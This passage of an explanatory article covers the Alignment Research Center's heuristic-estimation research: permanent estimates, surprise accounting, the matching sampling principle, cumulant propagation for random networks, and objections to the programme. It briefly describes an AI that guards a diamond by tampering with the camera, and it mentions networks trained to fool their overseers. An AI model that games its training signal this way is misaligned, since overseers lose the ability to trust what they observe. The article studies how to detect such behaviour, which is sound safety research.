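| 110, 110, 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.157 | 0 |

The regression merge does better on the third matrix, but its other results are odd. All three estimates for the first matrix are exactly right, yet merging them gives a different number, 8.68. For the last matrix, the merge gives a negative number, although the matrix has no negative entries and so can't have a negative permanent.

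The Alignment Research Center allows G to make a bad estimate, as long as G can correct it when given an argument that reveals the problem. Rounding negative estimates up to zero for non-negative matrices would not work, because it raises some estimates and lowers none, so the merged estimates would no longer be right on average. Christiano and colleagues consider returning one fixed constant for all non-negative matrices and a refitted combination for the rest. This might satisfy every formal condition, but it would ignore all three arguments whenever the matrix is non-negative, which is the case at issue.

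The formula in the last column of the table has a much better motivation. It starts with the matrix-sum estimate, which doesn't account for the rules that the entries come from different rows and different columns. Multiplying by row/matrix corrects for the row rule, and multiplying by column/matrix corrects for the column rule. If we presume the corrections are independent, we can apply both, which gives row × column / matrix. This estimate is never negative for a non-negative matrix.

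This estimate isn't accurate, though. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, the permanent averages 0.5 and the estimate averages 0.41 (taking it as 0 for the matrix of zeros). Replacing the matrix-sum estimate with one that picks n different entries raises the average only to 0.47. With normally distributed entries, the formula is undefined when the entries sum to zero. Accuracy concerns adding multiples of predictors, while this merge multiplies them.

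### Approximating permanents does not settle the merging problem

The Alignment Research Center also wrote in its research update that the permanent cannot be approximated efficiently, which is too broad. *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix* (Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, 2004) gives a randomised algorithm that efficiently approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries, to within any chosen relative error. When the entries are 0 or 1, the permanent counts the ways to match every row with a different column using only entries equal to 1. The algorithm takes a random walk through these matchings and through incomplete ones that leave out one row and one column. It weights the incomplete matchings so that complete matchings come up often enough, and it estimates the count from the samples.

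The remark is right about matrices with negative entries. As Jerrum and colleagues note, an efficient approximation for such matrices would let one compute the permanents of 0-1 matrices exactly. Nearly all the matrices in ARC's test have negative entries, since a 3 × 3 matrix drawn from D has none with probability 1/512.

Even for non-negative matrices, the random walk doesn't solve the merging problem. G has to combine the arguments it receives, but the walk finds the permanent without using the row, column or matrix estimates. It therefore doesn't show how to combine arguments about quantities for which no such algorithm exists.

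### Why the authors rejected accuracy

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Their reasons include the two test problems and the need to choose D, which they consider perhaps the greatest limitation. G is supposed to turn a state of knowledge into an estimate, but knowledge about one expression does not include a distribution of other expressions.

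The normal-variables problem gives fairly weak support for this verdict, because the hardness theorem covers only exact linear merges, the wider claim is a conjecture, and the sampling algorithm works whenever the predictors are not too redundant. Someone content with approximate accuracy could reasonably keep using the average-error version.

The permanent is more damaging, because the negative estimate persists even when we average only over non-negative matrices, which are rare in the original distribution. If we refit the regression, with a constant term, to 3 × 3 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the estimate for the last matrix in the table falls from −0.157 to about −0.44, and the weight on the matrix-sum estimate falls from −0.30 to −1.37. So the additive form of the merge seems to be at fault. The refit also shows how much the estimate for a single matrix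 depends on which other matrices we average over.

Two examples are few to generalise from, particularly as the permanent is a special case of the hafnian. But the objection to D does not depend on either example. For the sum of twenty digits, D could range over the digits of other square roots, of other irrational numbers, or of sums of a different length, and the problem gives no reason to prefer one of these.

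## Use in explaining neural networks, and ARC's turn to beating random sampling

ARC wants a heuristic estimator mainly to explain why neural networks behave as they do. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which looks for structures inside a network that people can understand, with formal verification, which tries to prove statements about a network's behaviour.

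Large networks may not meet the requirements of either field, because parts of a network may be too complicated for any person to follow, and a proof has to exclude every exception, however unlikely. Heuristic arguments avoid both requirements. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman imagines an explanation written in a formal language. Only an algorithm has to read the explanation, so it may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. It only has to support an estimate, so it can presume independence where a proof would have to establish it.

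### Three uses for an explanation

Christiano and colleagues had three applications in mind. The most ambitious is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model gets a good result for an unusual reason. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and we train it to keep the diamond visible on a camera. The picture will look right if the diamond is safe, but also if the system has tampered with the camera. Loss, the measure of error in training, is low in both cases. The proposed method works as follows:

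1. Measure the model's average loss on the training inputs, which is low.
2. Find a set of arguments Π from which G also estimates a low average loss.
3. For a new input, ask G to estimate the loss on that input from the same Π.
4. If the actual loss is low but G's estimate is not, flag the input, because the usual reasons don't account for the good result.

This is why ARC wants G to use only the arguments it receives. For example, an estimator that simply ran Neyman's circuit of three integers would return 1 in the rare case where a equals c, and would miss the anomaly.

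In safe distillation, developers train a fast model to imitate a slower, trusted one. The two models can agree on all the training inputs and still differ on others. ARC hopes that an explanation of the trusted model's behaviour would help developers train the fast model to match that behaviour on unusual inputs too.

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in tests. Neyman gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million. ARC has tried estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models.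 According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the model's internals beat naive sampling. Importance sampling, which draws the relevant inputs more often and corrects for this, did better still.

### Cherry-picked arguments

Networks are too large for people to write these arguments by hand, so an optimisation process would have to find them. This is dangerous because a search for arguments that produce a low estimate may find misleading ones, and even valid arguments can mislead. In the example of the twenty digits, the true sum is 78 and G's estimate without any proofs is 90. Eleven of the digits are below 5. If G receives only the correct proofs about those eleven, its estimate falls to 58.5, and if it receives only those about the other nine, its estimate rises to 109.5.

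ARC's partial answer is surprise accounting, which scores an explanation by adding how surprising the explanation itself is to how surprising the behaviour remains once we accept it. The total is usually measured in bits, and lower is better.

Suppose a circuit with ten input bits outputs 0 on all 1,024 possible inputs. If we treat each output as a coin flip, this is 1,024 bits of surprise. Listing the outputs one by one doesn't reduce the total, because each takes one bit to state. But suppose the last gate combines a signal with its own negation, so it always outputs 0. If about one in a thousand random circuits has wiring like this, pointing it out takes about 10 bits and leaves no further surprise.

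This scoring discourages explanations that merely pile up convenient coincidences. It works best for behaviour we have already observed, such as low average loss. It gives less protection when we estimate how often an unseen catastrophe would happen, because we have no observation to compare with the estimate, and a biased selection of arguments could make the catastrophe look rarer than it is.

### From modelling activations to matching sampling

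In 2024 ARC was trying to explain neural networks by modelling their activations, the numbers that the neurons produce. One such method treats the activations in each layer as jointly normal, and calculates their means and covariances from those of the previous layer. A model that tracks too little information gives wrong answers. For example, in the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" with random input bits, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives a probability of 1/16 that the circuit outputs true. The correct probability is 1/8, because both brackets contain x₂.

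According to Neyman, ARC wanted mechanistic estimates but had no standard for how good they needed to be. In 2025 it chose random sampling as the benchmark. This method estimates a network's average output by running the network on N random inputs and taking the mean. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, however complicated the network is.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well. Let M be an architecture with parameters θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The principle says that each architecture has an estimator G, and each setting of θ has an explanation π of at most about the same length as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

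- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of M, the time that sampling would need.
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs.
- G is mechanistic.

In symbols, the condition on the error is

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ].

Without the context c, π could contain the average output, and G could return it. A context of 100 bits allows 2¹⁰⁰ different questions about the same network, far too many for π to contain an answer to each.

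Neyman uses a circuit with 100 input bits to explain why ARC thinks this is possible. A simple argument suggests the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. If π shows that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, G can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer in a tenth of the time. If it can check only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore conjectures only that G can match sampling in general, although it expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

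An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds π while the network trains. The algorithm must take about as long as the training, which would roughly double the total compute.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Michael Winer, another ARC researcher, illustrates the rule in ARC's *Mike's-Eye View* with a function λ that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1.

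Suppose we want the average of λ over the first 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion. We evaluate λ at 1,000 of them, and the values add up to 20. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/1,000 = 0.02. The mechanistic estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. It counts λ as 0 at every unevaluated number, because +1 and −1 are equally likely by default and, under the presumption of independence, the known values carry no information about the others.

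The next value is equally likely to move the mechanistic estimate up or down by 1/2³⁰. (Winer's post gives half this amount, apparently by mistake.) The expected change is therefore zero, as iterated estimation requires. Sampling also meets this requirement under its own assumption that the unseen values average 0.02, like the known ones. The expected new estimate is then 20.02/1,001, or 0.02. The two methods differ only in whether they use the known values as evidence about the rest.

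If the values behave as if independent, the true average will typically be within about 0.00003 of zero, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03. If they don't, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC claims that some argument would then explain the failure, and that G could use it to correct the estimate.

The matching sampling principle and the notion of accuracy that ARC rejected in 2024 both evaluate an estimator by its average performance over a distribution. But the principle tests the size of the error, whereas accuracy tests whether the error is uncorrelated with certain predictors. The estimator 2a for Y = 2a + 3b passed all three accuracy tests, but its average squared error is 9, so any limit below 9 would rule it out.

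The choice of distribution is also less arbitrary here than for the sum of twenty digits. The process that trained a network could have produced many others from different random starting points, and the second version of the principle averages over all of these networks.

### Wide random networks

The best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternately multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and apply a fixed function to each number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights, when its inputs are independent standard normals, without running the network on any input.

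The average output is easy to calculate for one neuron in the first layer. Suppose the neuron has two independent standard normal inputs with weights 3 and 4, and uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Later layers are harder because ReLU outputs are not normal and neurons that share inputs are correlated.

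Wu and colleagues handle this with cumulants, statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. All those above the second order are zero, because the inputs are normal.
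2. At each matrix of weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, approximate the function by a polynomial, and use it to estimate the new cumulants up to some order K.
4. At the output, return the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

For a network with n neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/nᴷ. This rate requires adjustments for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because these cumulants don't become small as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width.

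Wu and colleagues prove that the basic method matches sampling, which takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². Storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time to order n/ε² when ε² is at most of order 1/n². The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, so they don't cover ReLU, but Wu and colleagues believe they can extend them to general activation functions.

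The experiments did use ReLU. On networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by estimating how often an output neuron's value would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the typical error stayed below 30 percent. Sampling with the same budget would usually produce no such event.

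All these networks have random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, from random to trained networks, to be much harder. ARC's experience with very small trained networks supports this. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that serious work on one with 432 parameters did not lead to full understanding.

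### Permanents again, and a public contest

ARC also returned to matrix permanents in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), which covers several problems that require estimating the average of a long product. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step so that it doesn't grow too large. It roughly matches or beats sampling at counting the solutions of random logical formulas and at measuring the region where several random half-spaces overlap.

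The results for permanents depend on the matrix's entries. If each entry is +1 or −1 at random, matching sampling is trivial because the n! products in the permanent are pairwise uncorrelated. We can evaluate some of these products and count the rest as zero, as in Winer's example. For random matrices of zeros and ones, ARC's method does not yet match sampling. These methods, like the random walk for non-negative matrices, avoid the merging problem of 2024.

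ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic methods could always do strictly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after m runs is proportional to 1/m, so the sum of these errors over all m is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this holds for several problems but is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which does not refute the matching sampling principle because that principle only requires mechanistic methods to match sampling.

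Deep networks remain a weakness even when the weights are random. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants may use any method, including sampling, to estimate the average activations of random MLPs within a fixed computing budget. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then changed to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 closed to entries in October 2026.

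The Phase 1 outcome shows that ARC's advantage over sampling depends on the networks being wide and shallow. It doesn't refute the principle that a good mechanistic method exists, because the method could exist even if contestants don't find it in a few weeks.

### Objections to the programme

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 and explained his doubts that year in a series of posts, which ARC has drawn attention to. He gives the ambitious version of the plan almost no chance of success, and he says his former colleagues usually put the chance at 10 to 20 percent.

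He worries most about facts that a network has simply learned from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains this further. An explanation must be able to take such facts as given. But then it might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever asked to, which is what ARC wants to explain.

ARC now answers that it will take only facts about the data as given, and will explain everything the network computes from them. For instance, ARC should be able to work out from the rules of chess and the weights of a chess network how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning. Winer adds that training has optimised the network's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimised the world's data in this way. So ARC can learn about the data from samples while refusing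 to trust samples of the network's behaviour.

Matolcsi also doubts that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything relevant to deception. ARC currently answers that π should describe the structure that training has put into the network, and that G can handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

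These replies make the plan more definite but also more demanding, because ARC can no longer set aside a difficult computational fact as something the network merely learned. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and giving it to an estimator as advice, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Another difficulty comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient analysis of the finished network could explain how it works. ARC therefore plans to build π during training, by recording each new structure as it forms, but it hasn't yet shown that it can do this for a realistic network.

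Mechanistic anomaly detection is the least developed part of the plan. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and that he cannot explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it studies why models get low loss.
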